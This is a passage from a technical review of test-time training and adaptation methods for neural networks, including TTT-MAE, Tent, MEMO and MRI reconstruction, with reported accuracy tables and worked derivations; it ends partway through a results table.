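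TTT++ also replaces rotation with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of one image and different features to different images. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Error (%) | No adaptation | Penalty only | Contrastive task only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 29.1 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
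| VisDA-C | 58.7 | 39.6 | 25.7 | 22.5 |

VisDA-C tests a network trained on synthetic images with photographs of real objects. On all three datasets the contrastive task helped more than the penalty, which had no effect by itself on CIFAR-10.1. The penalty also needs many test images, because a single image has no covariance to compare. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100 classes need more than a thousand samples, so they keep a queue of features from recent batches. TTT++ therefore doesn't solve the problem of drifting features for a model that has to adapt to one image and then reset.

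### How much the auxiliary label reveals

Liu and colleagues also asked how accurate the main branch can be if the features do stay in place. They assume that the source model solved both tasks perfectly, that the labels of the two tasks occur together as often as before, and that the test features match the training features, both overall and for each auxiliary label. Accuracy on the main task is then at least

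Σ P(y_s) · max{0, 2(max P(y_m | y_s) − 0.5)},

where the sum runs over auxiliary labels y_s and the inner maximum over main labels y_m. If each auxiliary label goes with one particular main label 90% of the time, accuracy is at least 80%.

They also give an exact formula for the case in which the network has overfitted so badly that its features contain nothing about the main label beyond the auxiliary label:

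accuracy = Σ P(y_s) Σ P(y_m | y_s)².

With two classes and the same 90% agreement, this comes to 82%.

Rotation does very badly by both formulas. The program picks the angle at random, so the angle is unrelated to the class. With ten equally common classes, the lower bound is zero and the second formula gives 10%, the same as guessing. Yet rotation improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in the original experiments, probably because the features a network needs to find the angle also describe the object's shape, and a few small training steps leave those features largely intact. The formulas are therefore more useful as a warning about long training on the auxiliary task than as an explanation of why short training works.

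Lu and Nemati (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, take a similar approach using information theory. Their main task is to predict, 24 hours ahead, whether an intensive-care patient will need a ventilator. They assume that the auxiliary label Y_s is related to the main label Y_m only through the shared features. The lowest error possible with those features is then at most

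½H(Y_m | Y_s),

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the main label once the auxiliary label is known. If the auxiliary label settles the matter, H is 0 and so is the error. If it reveals nothing and the two outcomes are equally common, H is 1 and the bound is 50%.

Lu and Nemati also give a lower bound that rises with the same quantity. This bound needs a stronger assumption, that the features reveal no more about the main label than the auxiliary label does. Without it, the features could identify every patient who will need a ventilator while an unrelated auxiliary label identified none. Their auxiliary task is sensible whether or not this assumption holds. It hides parts of a patient's record, most often the measurements that matter most for predicting ventilation, and trains the network to fill them in.

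### Joint training that did not prepare the network

There is no general reason to expect joint training alone to make the two tasks' gradients agree, though the rotation task may have given that impression. At the exact minimum of the joint loss, the tasks' average gradients on the shared layers sum to zero, so they are either both zero or point in opposite directions. Any agreement has to come from individual inputs, or from a shifted distribution, whose gradients differ from the training average.

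Bartler and colleagues found a case where test-time training on the label-free task reduced accuracy on the real one. They replaced rotation prediction with BYOL, a loss that trains a network to predict its features for one altered copy of an image from its features for another. Joint training with this loss and stronger image alterations gave 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, compared with 64.3% for their plain network. But one gradient step on each test image reduced accuracy to 73.5%, and ten steps reduced it further.

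The average drop of half a point is smaller than the variation between the three training runs, which was about 0.8 points. The results for individual corruptions are more convincing. Accuracy fell on nine of the 15, and on pixelated images it fell from 65.0% to 62.1%, a much larger change than the variation between runs.

Their remedy, MT3, is a form of meta-learning: it trains the network to have a low classification loss after the update. The link with gradient alignment is direct. For a small step,

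ℓ_m(θ − η∇ℓ_s) ≈ ℓ_m(θ) − η⟨∇ℓ_m, ∇ℓ_s⟩,

so minimising the left-hand side rewards a low main loss and a large inner product together. Labels are available during training, so the program can do there what nobody can do at test time.

After meta-learning, the step raised accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6% and helped on every corruption. This is good evidence that a network can learn alignment. But the 4.2-point gain overstates the benefit, because meta-learning also lowered the starting accuracy. Compared with the jointly trained network without adaptation, MT3 gained 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.9 points on the 100-class version.

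In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the conflict by training the two tasks separately. They argue that joint training lets the tasks interfere with each other, and that under severe shift the auxiliary updates can degrade the shared features further. They train one network on labels and another with a contrastive loss, then train the second to match the first's features so that the first network's classifier can use its output. At test time they update only the second network.

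On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, accuracy rose from 66.0% for the unadapted classifier to 87.4%. The matched network accounted for some of this gain, reaching up to 71.7% before any test-time update. The final accuracy is higher than the 81.5% Barbeau and colleagues report for TTT++, but lower than the roughly 90% implied by Liu and colleagues' own error of 9.8%, which they obtained with a stronger source model and larger batches.

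### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot settle

Recent theory is more explicit about where the missing information comes from. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, treat the adapted parameters as an unknown quantity about which each input provides evidence. The prediction then depends on both the input itself and the updated parameters. To say which parameters an input favours, they score each setting by

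exp(−β_t ℓ(x; θ)),

where ℓ is the label-free loss and the number β_t sets how much weight the new input gets against what was known before. Choosing ℓ is thus an assumption about how inputs and labels are related. Minimising entropy, for instance, amounts to assuming that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, still assume that gradients agree, but they allow for some disagreement. Near the source parameters, they require

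⟨∇ℓ_s, ∇ℓ_m⟩ ≥ a‖∇ℓ_m‖² − ζ,

where both losses are averages over the test distribution, a is positive, and ζ measures how imperfect the auxiliary loss is. When the main gradient is long, the right-hand side is positive and the gradients must agree. Once its squared length falls below ζ/a, they may disagree. So the guarantee is strongest for a model that is doing badly and disappears for one that is nearly right, which fits the two-layer example with a true label of 1.2. Zhou and colleagues also measure success against the nearby parameters that minimise the auxiliary loss, since without labels an algorithm has no way to aim for anything better.

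Better guarantees exist for some special problems. Niu and colleagues mention linear denoising, where a change in the amount of noise can be corrected exactly because the noisy data must be consistent with the reconstruction. They conclude that no existing theory gives a guarantee for test-time adaptation in general.

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) shows why one shouldn't expect such a guarantee. Suppose two situations produce identical unlabelled evidence, but adapting is right in one and wrong in the other. If the two are equally likely, any rule for deciding whether to adapt will be wrong at least half the time. A cleverer rule or a larger model doesn't help, because the evidence is the same in both situations.

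They work out the details for a simple classifier. Inputs from two equally common classes are normally distributed around −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier puts its threshold at 0. At test time the whole distribution may have shifted by δ. The classifier can either keep its threshold or move it to the average of n unlabelled inputs. Moving it corrects for the shift but adds noise from the small sample.

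For each n, there is a critical distance above which moving the threshold is better than keeping it, and below which it is worse. For large n this distance is close to √5/√n, or about 0.22 for a hundred inputs. For a single input it is about 2, half the distance between the class centres. This is the same trade-off between bias and variance as in the autoencoder theorem, and here one input is rarely enough to justify the correction. Gradient-based methods stay close to the trained parameters, so this noise affects them less, but they also correct less of the shift.

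More inputs don't help if the cause of the shift is not the one the method assumes. Suppose that the average test input is now 1. The whole distribution may have moved by 1, or the classes may have stayed where they were while the higher one grew from 50% to 75% of cases. With so many inputs that the average is exact, the error rates are:

| What changed | Keep the threshold at 0 | Move it to the average |
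|---|---|---|
| Both classes moved by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The higher class became more common | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the best threshold is about −0.27, so the correction goes in the wrong direction. The average alone can't distinguish the two cases, but a histogram of a few hundred inputs could, because it would show two equal humps in the first case and one large hump and one small one in the second.

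## Choosing the auxiliary task and the number of steps

An auxiliary task helps only if solving it makes the network change its features in a useful way. Sun and colleagues concluded that the task has to be "both well defined and non-trivial", as the rotation task illustrates. If the rotation branch already gives the right angle a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01 and its gradient is close to zero, so the update changes almost nothing. If the picture looks the same at every angle, the best the branch can do is give each of the four angles a probability of 0.25, for a loss of about 1.39. Training can then lower the loss only by memorising accidental details of that picture, which is unlikely to help the network name the object.

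### Where rotation prediction fails

Sun and colleagues found that test-time training with rotation prediction didn't help every class in the video frames of VID-Robust. Compared with joint training alone, it raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on cats from 52.0% to 54.7%, but left aeroplanes at 70.2%. They found that most of the aeroplane frames had black margins on two sides, which give the network an easy clue to the angle of rotation. They also point out that even a person often can't tell whether a picture of an aeroplane in the sky has been rotated.

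These frames may therefore fail in both ways. If the margins are on opposite sides, they show whether the frame is sideways, which makes half of the task trivial. They don't show whether it is upside down, and a plane against a plain sky may not show that either. The explanation is plausible, but Sun and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and accuracy on cars also stayed the same, at 42.6%. The largest gain, on ships, is weak evidence too. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8%, or from six ninths to seven ninths, which suggests there were few ship clips.

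Gandelsman and colleagues looked for classes on which predicting rotation should fail as an auxiliary task. They ran an ordinary ImageNet classifier on the validation images and on copies turned by 90 degrees, discarded classes with accuracy below 60%, and kept the five whose accuracy changed least. Most of these images were views from above, in which every orientation looks equally plausible. On these classes, test-time training with rotation reduced the number of correct answers, while their reconstruction-based method increased it. Each class has only 50 images, but they had chosen the classes with a separate network, so they weren't simply picking the cases where rotation had done badly. They add that predicting rotation can be too easy for outdoor scenes, where the horizon alone gives the angle.

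A recent version of the task avoids some of this ambiguity. *Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies rotation prediction to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. Its method, RoTTT, gives the model both the original image and a rotated copy. The model has to write the rotation's direction, its size (small, medium or large) and its exact angle. Because the model can compare the two images, it can usually determine the angle even for a frog photographed from above. After eight gradient steps on LoRA parameters, the model answers the user's question about the unrotated image.

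Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested RoTTT on four models and five benchmarks. It improved every score, but the gains were small. On the four benchmarks scored out of 100, every gain was below one point except LLaVA-NeXT-7B's rise from 42.6 to 44.6 on MMVet, a set of open-ended questions about images. The gains also depended on the settings. On MME, the fifth benchmark, the same model's score rose from 1,788 to 1,811, but it stayed at 1,788 if the model had to predict only the angle, or if the LoRA rank was 4 instead of 8. The researchers compared these settings on benchmarks that also appear in their main results, so some of the gain may come from choosing the settings that scored best.

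### Reconstructing the hidden parts of an image

Gandelsman and colleagues wanted a task suited to a wider range of images, and chose the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for pre-training. It divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and hides 75% of them at random. An encoder turns the 49 visible patches into features, and a smaller decoder predicts the hidden pixels from these features. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches.

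Neighbouring parts of a natural image tend to be alike, so the hidden patches are partly predictable. The share of hidden patches controls how hard the task is. Gandelsman and colleagues tried three values at test time on ImageNet-C at severity 5, taking ten gradient steps on each image:

| Patches hidden | Average accuracy (%) | Gaussian noise | Elastic distortion | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
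| No adaptation | 32.1 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 68.3 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 68.3 |
| 75% | 39.6 | 25.1 | 45.5 | 37.9 | 67.7 |
| 90% | 34.8 | 21.4 | 43.0 | 27.2 | 62.7 |

Hiding 90% of each image was worse than hiding 75% on all 15 corruptions, and on snow and brightness it was clearly worse than not adapting. This fits the idea that too hard a task does harm, though the comparison somewhat favours 75% because that value was used in pre-training. Between 50% and 75%, the best choice depends on the corruption, which a user may not know in advance.

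### Why the encoder stays frozen while the classifier trains

The full method, TTT-MAE, starts from a large vision transformer that He and colleagues had pre-trained to reconstruct ImageNet images. It also needs a classifier, or head, to turn the encoder's features into class probabilities. Gandelsman and colleagues compared three ways of training this head.

Fine-tuning, the usual method, trains the encoder and the head together on labelled images. The encoder then develops features that are useful for recognition but not for reconstruction, and the head comes to rely on them. At test time, the reconstruction loss moves the encoder back towards features useful for reconstruction and does nothing to preserve the recognition-only ones, so the head loses part of its input.

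"Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders" freezes the encoder and trains only the head, a smaller vision transformer. The head learns to classify using features from an encoder trained only for reconstruction. Test-time training continues to train the encoder for reconstruction, so the head is more likely to still be able to use its features. Joint training on both losses had worked for rotation, but in the paper's experiments with the masked autoencoder it did not match the frozen encoder's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

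For each test image, the program makes a batch of 128 copies, each with a different random mask, and updates the encoder and decoder with 20 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It then passes the unmasked image through the updated encoder and the unchanged head, and restores the original weights. Freezing the decoder made almost no difference.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The averages cover all 15 corruptions.

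| Corruption | Fine-tuned, no adaptation (%) | Frozen encoder, no adaptation | TTT-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.0 | 17.4 | 30.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 32.4 | 31.6 | 50.7 |
| Defocus blur | 33.9 | 24.2 | 34.4 |
| Contrast | 7.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Brightness | 67.5 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Average | 34.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 |

TTT-MAE had the highest accuracy on every corruption. The frozen-encoder column isolates the effect of the updates, but someone who had no plans to adapt would probably fine-tune instead. The average gain is 11.2 points over the frozen encoder but 8.9 over the fine-tuned network, and the gain on defocus blur almost disappears in the second comparison.

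These gains are much larger than those from rotation, which raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 2.1% to 3.1%. The change of task doesn't explain all of the difference, because TTT-MAE uses a far larger network with extensive pre-training. It also needs far more computation per image.

With the same settings, TTT-MAE raised accuracy from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them) and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions). The gains were smaller on a shift over time. Gandelsman and colleagues sorted a century of American yearbook portraits by date, trained a gender classifier on an earlier quarter, and tested it on the most recent one. Training on the oldest quarter gave 76.1% accuracy without adaptation and 76.4% with it, a difference of about 15 pictures out of 5,062. Training on the third quarter raised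 these figures to 78.2% and 79.4%.

### How many steps to take on one image

With the rotation method, Sun and colleagues could reuse the learning rate from the end of training. The masked autoencoder's learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of pre-training, so Gandelsman and colleagues had to choose a new one and an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps).

They first tried AdamW, the optimiser used in pre-training. Accuracy rose and then fell with more steps, so AdamW needed early stopping. Engineers normally choose when to stop by checking accuracy on a labelled validation set, but there is no such set for a single test image from an unknown distribution. With SGD, accuracy was still rising after 20 steps on every shift they tried, and they stopped there only to save computation. In one example, the classification loss was still falling after 500 steps.

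AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so parameters with very small gradients can move about as far as the others, while SGD moves them very little. This may be why SGD kept more of what the network had learned in pre-training, though the experiments don't test this explanation. AdamW can still be used for short runs, as in RoTTT, which takes eight steps.

Continuing with SGD is a convenient rule, but the evidence for it came from accuracy on labelled test sets. Gandelsman and colleagues kept their ImageNet-C settings for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, so the results on those two datasets are a useful check.

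Accuracy can also fall before it rises. On the brightness corruption at severity 5, it fell from 68.3% to 67.7% after ten steps, then reached 69.1% after 20, so stopping at ten would have made adaptation look harmful. Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 39.6% after ten steps and 43.3% after 20.

### Using a scanner's measurements to decide when to stop

In medical image reconstruction, there is a better way to decide when to stop, because the input contains partial evidence about the correct output. In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Darestani, Liu and Heckel studied magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. It can shorten the scan by recording only some of these frequencies, and a neural network then reconstructs the full image.

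Let y be the measurements, x the true image, and A the known operation that turns an image into measurements. The network f starts from a rough reconstruction x₀ and outputs an improved image. During training, each scan contributes the sum of two losses:

‖x − f(x₀)‖₁/‖x‖₁ + ‖y − A f(x₀)‖₁/‖y‖₁.

When a model reconstructs an image from a scanner's measurements, its output can be converted back into measurements and compared with those the scanner took. This loss is available at test time because it needs no label, unlike a loss that compares the output with the true image.

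Many images are consistent with the same incomplete measurements, and the measurements contain noise, so a network that trains too long can fit the measurements more closely while its image gets worse. To avoid this, Darestani and colleagues hold out a random part of the measurements, train on the rest, and stop when the error on the held-out part begins to rise. In their experiments, that error closely tracked the true quality of the image.

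In MRI reconstruction, error on held-out measurements can be used to decide when to stop training, because those measurements are part of the image the network has to produce. A classifier has no equivalent check. Stopping when the reconstruction of held-out patches of a photograph gets worse would select the step at which the network reconstructs those patches best, which may not be the step at which its class prediction is most accurate.

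Darestani and colleagues tested four changes between training and use. The table gives structural similarity (SSIM) scores for a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for images. A perfect reconstruction has an SSIM of 1.

| Change | Fixed network, old data | Test-time training, old data | Fixed network, new data | Reported gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees to brains | 0.8521 | 0.9225 | 0.9187 | 98.6% |
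| One hospital's knee scans to another's | 0.6830 | 0.7226 | 0.7164 | 87.4% |
| One type of brain scan to another | 0.8506 | 0.9067 | 0.9026 | 96.3% |
| A quarter of the measurements to half | 0.8385 | 0.9176 | 0.9004 | 97.4% |

In each case, a network trained on the wrong data and then adapted did slightly better than a fixed network trained on the right data. These results are much stronger than any in image classification, but the reported percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the gap between two fixed networks with the gap between two adapted ones. That gap can also shrink because adaptation makes the better network worse.

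That happened with VarNet, a more advanced network, when the hospital changed. The reported gap closed by 87.3%. Adaptation improved the network trained on the original hospital's scans from 0.7062 to 0.7247, but a fixed network trained on the new hospital's scans scored 0.7442. Adaptation therefore made up only about half of the difference between those two networks.

Much of the improvement on brain scans may come from the measurements themselves. A convolutional network with random initial weights, fitted to only one brain scan, scored 0.9046. That is about three quarters of the way from the score of the fixed network trained on knees (0.8521) to that of the adapted network (0.9225). The comparison is rough because the untrained network had a different design.

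When Darestani and colleagues left the agreement loss out of the original training, test-time training lowered SSIM in six of eight combinations of network and shift. In one example, image quality fell sharply and then recovered slowly, as if the network were losing what it had learned and training from scratch. ZS-SSL, an earlier method, needs no special training because it repeatedly splits one scan's measurements into separate parts for input, training and validation. On a smaller set of brain scans, ZS-SSL closed 93.1% of the gap and took 59 minutes per image slice, while Darestani and colleagues' method closed 97.1% and took 13 minutes.

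They also tried a design closer to the rotation method, with one branch for reconstruction and another for removing added noise. This design closed none of the performance gap between knee and brain images. The agreement loss, by contrast, applies directly to the image the user wants.

Sometimes the loss can even identify the shift exactly. Suppose that the true signal lies in a known subspace and has variance 1 in each direction there, while the noise has variance s² in every direction. The best linear estimate projects the measurement onto the subspace and multiplies it by α = 1/(1 + s²). A model trained with s² = 0.25 will use 0.8, but if s² rises to 1, the right factor is 0.5. Everything outside the subspace is noise, so its size reveals the new s². Darestani and colleagues build this into a label-free loss whose expected value for each signal direction is

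(1 − α)² + α²s²,

which is lowest at exactly the right α. They add that this loss works only for changes in the amount of noise, and that other shifts might need other losses.

A network can do poorly on new data because the inputs are hard, even when there is no shift to correct. On a set of scans chosen for being hard to reconstruct, a network trained on similar scans did barely better than one trained on ordinary scans, so there was almost no performance gap for test-time training to close. Test-time training lowered SSIM on these scans from 0.6861 to 0.6806.

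Holding out measurements is still a standard suggestion. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that networks trained on all of a scan's measurements may fit the noise, and calls a separate validation subset a promising remedy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) address the repeated training instead with *D2SA*, which adapts to a patient using all of the image slices together, then refines the result for each slice.

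### Newer tasks for images and video

Auxiliary tasks for image classification have multiplied since 2020, but changing the task may matter less than making its features usable by the classifier. Barbeau and colleagues compared four earlier methods on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5:

| Method | Auxiliary task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTT++ | Matching two altered copies of an image | 81.5 |
| ClusT3 | Grouping features into clusters | 80.2 |
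| NC-TTT | Contrasting features with noisy versions | 82.2 |
| ReC-TTT | Reconstructing one encoder's features from another's | 82.9 |

The auxiliary tasks differ a good deal, but the results are within three percentage points of each other. CTA, the method proposed in the paper that reports this comparison, reached 87.4% with the same task as TTT++, after matching the task's features to the classifier's. All four earlier methods were less accurate on zoom blur than a plain network without adaptation, which scored 92.4%. This doesn't prove that the updates reduced accuracy, because each method starts from its own specially trained network.

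Video allows auxiliary tasks that a single image doesn't, such as predicting the next frame. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (Modi, Noel and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on this task instead of on reconstructing the current frame. Next-frame prediction worked better in the paper's comparison, perhaps because it requires information about motion. It also needed only one gradient step per frame, while an earlier video method based on TTT-MAE needed several to reach its best accuracy.

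Their system can also decide to take no step at all. It calculates a "surprise" score,

log(1 + v) × (1 − A),

where v measures the error in predicting the next frame and A is the similarity between the current frame's features and those of the last frame on which the network adapted. The network adapts when the score is at least one standard deviation above its recent average. A shaking camera produces a large v, but A stays near 1, so the score remains low. As described, the rule needs the next frame before it can decide about the current one, which would delay a live system slightly.

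Results from Modi and colleagues also show how much an auxiliary task's value can depend on the data. The main task was to mark out the objects or regions in each frame. With masked reconstruction and a reset after every frame, the score on COCO-Videos rose from 16.5 to 35.4. On the validation videos of KITTI-STEP, a set of driving scenes, the same procedure raised a different accuracy score only from 53.5 to 53.6.

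Another way to limit over-training is to give the auxiliary loss very little to change. Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, train a separate LoRA adapter for each known environment, using both labels and masked reconstruction. At test time they freeze all the adapters and use the reconstruction loss only to choose how to mix them:

θ = θ₀ + c₁Δ₁ + … + c_NΔ_N,

where θ₀ is the base model, Δ_k is the change made by adapter k, and c_k is its weight. Their action-recognition experiment has eight adapters, so the update changes only eight numbers, and a single step every 16 frames is enough by default. With so few numbers, the model has little room to memorise a frame. But someone has to collect labelled data from each environment beforehand, and an unfamiliar environment can only get a mixture of the existing adapters.

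## Training on the model's own predictions

A downloaded classifier usually lacks both the rotation branch needed for rotation prediction and the decoder needed for masked reconstruction. But it has normalisation layers and outputs probabilities, and several methods use one or both of these to adapt it without repeating its training.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

The simplest of these methods replaces a batch-normalised network's stored means and standard deviations with those computed from the test batch, and takes no gradient step.

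Suppose one channel (a single feature that the network measures across the image) had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, and fog changes these to 2 and 0.5. Normalising with the stored training values produces outputs around 2, which the later layers rarely received in training. Using the batch's own mean and standard deviation centres the outputs on 0 again, but this correction assumes that fog caused the whole change. If the channel responds to fur and the batch is mostly dogs, the dogs themselves raise the mean, and subtracting it removes evidence that the images show dogs.

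For a single image, Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020 to mix its statistics with the stored ones:

μ = (N/(N + 1)) μ_train + (1/(N + 1)) μ_test,

and likewise for the variance. With their suggested N of 16, the test image has a weight of only 1/17. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50, using the ImageNet-C summary score, on which lower is better. The score fell from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image at a time, and to 61.6 with batches of 256.

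Larger batches did not help on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are hard for many unrelated reasons. Using statistics from 256 images raised the error of a more robustly trained ResNet-50 from 96.1% to 96.8%.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, combined new statistics with a gradient step. Their loss is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has an equal share. They chose it because a model's low-entropy predictions are more often correct, and because entropy rises as corruption gets worse.

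For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It computes μ and σ in every normalisation layer from the batch, ignoring the stored values.
2. It outputs its predictions for the batch.
3. It takes one gradient step on their average entropy, changing only the scales γ and shifts β.
4. It keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

By default, Tent predicts before taking the gradient step, so each step affects only later batches. This saves a second pass through the network. It also makes the gradient step online adaptation rather than test-time training on the current input, although the normalization statistics do come from the current batch. Users can run the current batch through the network again if they want its predictions to benefit from the step.

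Wang and colleagues compared Tent with other methods on images corrupted at severity 5. The methods adapted to the test set before making their final predictions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, error (%) | CIFAR-100-C, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Rotation prediction | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| New statistics only | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

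Recomputing the normalization statistics on the test images accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points by which Tent reduces error on CIFAR-10-C. In this comparison, the rotation method also used the new statistics and did no better than the statistics alone. On ImageNet-C, Tent, predicting as the images arrived, had an error of 44.0% averaged over all severities, compared with 49.9% for the new statistics alone and 47.4% for the best robustly trained network in the comparison.

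The gradient step can have a much larger effect in a network that has no batch statistics to correct. Jung and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation and so computes its statistics within each input. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 rose from 31.6% to 51.2%, but accuracy on frost fell from 26.6% to 21.2%.

Jung and colleagues argue that scales and shifts are too limited, because they change each channel separately while corruption also changes how channels vary together. Adding a small matrix that mixes channels raised average accuracy to 55.2%. Almost all of that gain came from snow and frost, where plain Tent had done badly, and accuracy on shot noise fell. The matrix may therefore have helped more by preventing failures on particular corruptions than by correcting a general weakness.

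Wang and colleagues also reported that Tent did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or on ImageNetV2, a similar re-collection of ImageNet. Adapting a digit classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwriting reduced its error from 18.2% to 8.2% after ten passes, but adapting from handwriting to house numbers raised error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A model that starts out wrong on most inputs is a poor source of training signal, which probably explains the increase.

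Changes in entropy are also only weakly related to changes in the classification loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across the corrupted versions of CIFAR-100. Limiting the update to a few parameters seems to partly compensate for this. When Wang and colleagues let Tent change every parameter, it never did better than the unadapted model. On VisDA-C, though, changing everything except the final classifier lowered error to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% when Tent changed only the usual scales and shifts.

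### Pseudo-labels and teachers

A pseudo-label method treats the model's most probable class as the correct label and trains on it with the ordinary classification loss. Wang and colleagues tested a version that used only predictions above a confidence threshold.

Teacher-student methods try to get better labels by keeping two copies of the model, a teacher that produces the pseudo-labels and a student that trains on them. The teacher's weights are usually a slow running average of the student's, so one bad batch changes the labels only slightly. In CoTTA, a well-known example, the teacher also makes predictions for several altered copies of an input, and the method combines the results. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, object that such methods need a lot of computing resources.

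Confident predictions can still be wrong. Nguyen Phuong and colleagues checked the inputs that DeYO, a recent entropy-based method, had selected as reliable enough to train on, and found that the model's predictions were correct for only about 60–70% of them. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, DeYO selected 28% of the test images, and the model was right on just over half of those, or 15% of all the test images.

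### Why one view of one input teaches little

Wang and colleagues point out that minimising the entropy of one prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that already has the most. The arithmetic is easiest with two classes. Let the network output one number, the logit z, and let the probability of class 1 be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Class 1 is the answer when z is positive. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is −ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Therefore

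dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Gradient descent moves z in the opposite direction, by +z p(1 − p), so a positive z rises and a negative z falls. For example, z = 0.4 gives p = 0.599 and a gradient of −0.096. A unit step takes z to 0.496 and p to 0.622. The model still predicts class 1, and the update is the same whether that prediction is right or wrong.

Training on a pseudo-label has the same limitation. At z = 0.4, its gradient is −(1 − p), or −0.401, which has the same sign as the entropy gradient and is about four times as large. The difference is greatest at z = 0, where the model gives both classes equal probability. The entropy gradient is zero there, but a pseudo-label still sets one class as the target, which gives a gradient of size 0.5.

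With more classes, a step on the logits raises the logit of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H). For probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, this threshold is 0.34, so the top two logits both rise, but the first rises more and stays ahead. A step on a network's weights is less predictable because one weight affects many logits, and it can change the order of the classes.

In practice the benefit is small. Zhang and colleagues adapted the model to each image separately, mixing in the image's normalisation statistics, taking an entropy-minimisation step, and then resetting the model. The ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, improved from 71.4 to 70.4 for a ResNet-50 and from 48.0 to 47.9 for RVT, a small robust vision transformer.

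Entropy becomes more informative when several predictions share parameters. Suppose photograph A has a logit of 2, photograph B has a logit of −0.4, and the model can adjust only a number b, which it adds to both logits. Lowering A's entropy pushes b up with a gradient of 0.210, which outweighs the downward gradient of 0.096 from lowering B's entropy. b therefore moves in the direction that favours the more confident prediction. After three gradient steps of step size 1, B's logit is just above zero and its answer has changed.

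This is how Tent can correct a mistake without a label. If fog has lowered every logit, the parameter updates from the clear cases also correct the doubtful ones. But the same updates introduce an error if B did belong to the other class, and over a long stream of inputs, updates like these can lead to collapse.

A model can adapt to a single image when the task requires many predictions for that image, as in semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. Wang and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on street scenes from a video game and adapted it to real ones. Taking ten training steps on each image and then resetting the network raised its overlap score from 28.8 to 36.4, compared with 35.8 when they adapted it to the whole test set.

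Even with many inputs, a model can reach nearly the same low entropy with different answers. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on images with zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most accurate run had the second-highest entropy.

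### MEMO: entropy of an average over views

MEMO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, starts from the same average over AugMix copies that they tested without an update. With B copies, or views, the average is

p̄ = (1/B) Σ_i p(· | x_i).

It then takes one gradient step on H(p̄), changing all of the model's parameters, classifies the original image with the new parameters, and resets.

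Suppose three views give class 1 probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.35. Their average is 0.40, so p̄ favours class 2. The gradient for view j is

∂H(p̄)/∂z_j = −(1/B) ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)) p_j(1 − p_j),

where p̄ now stands for the average probability of class 1. For the view at 0.55 this is +0.033, so a unit step lowers its probability to 0.542. Minimising that view's own entropy would have raised it to 0.562. The average has supplied information that the view lacked, namely that the model changes its mind when the picture changes slightly. But if the majority of views are wrong, the update strengthens their mistake.

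The table compares MEMO with plain averaging over the views and with mixing in one image's normalisation statistics. The ImageNet-C columns give the summary score and the others give error rates; lower is better for both.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R (%) | RVT, ImageNet-C | RVT, ImageNet-R (%) | RVT, ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
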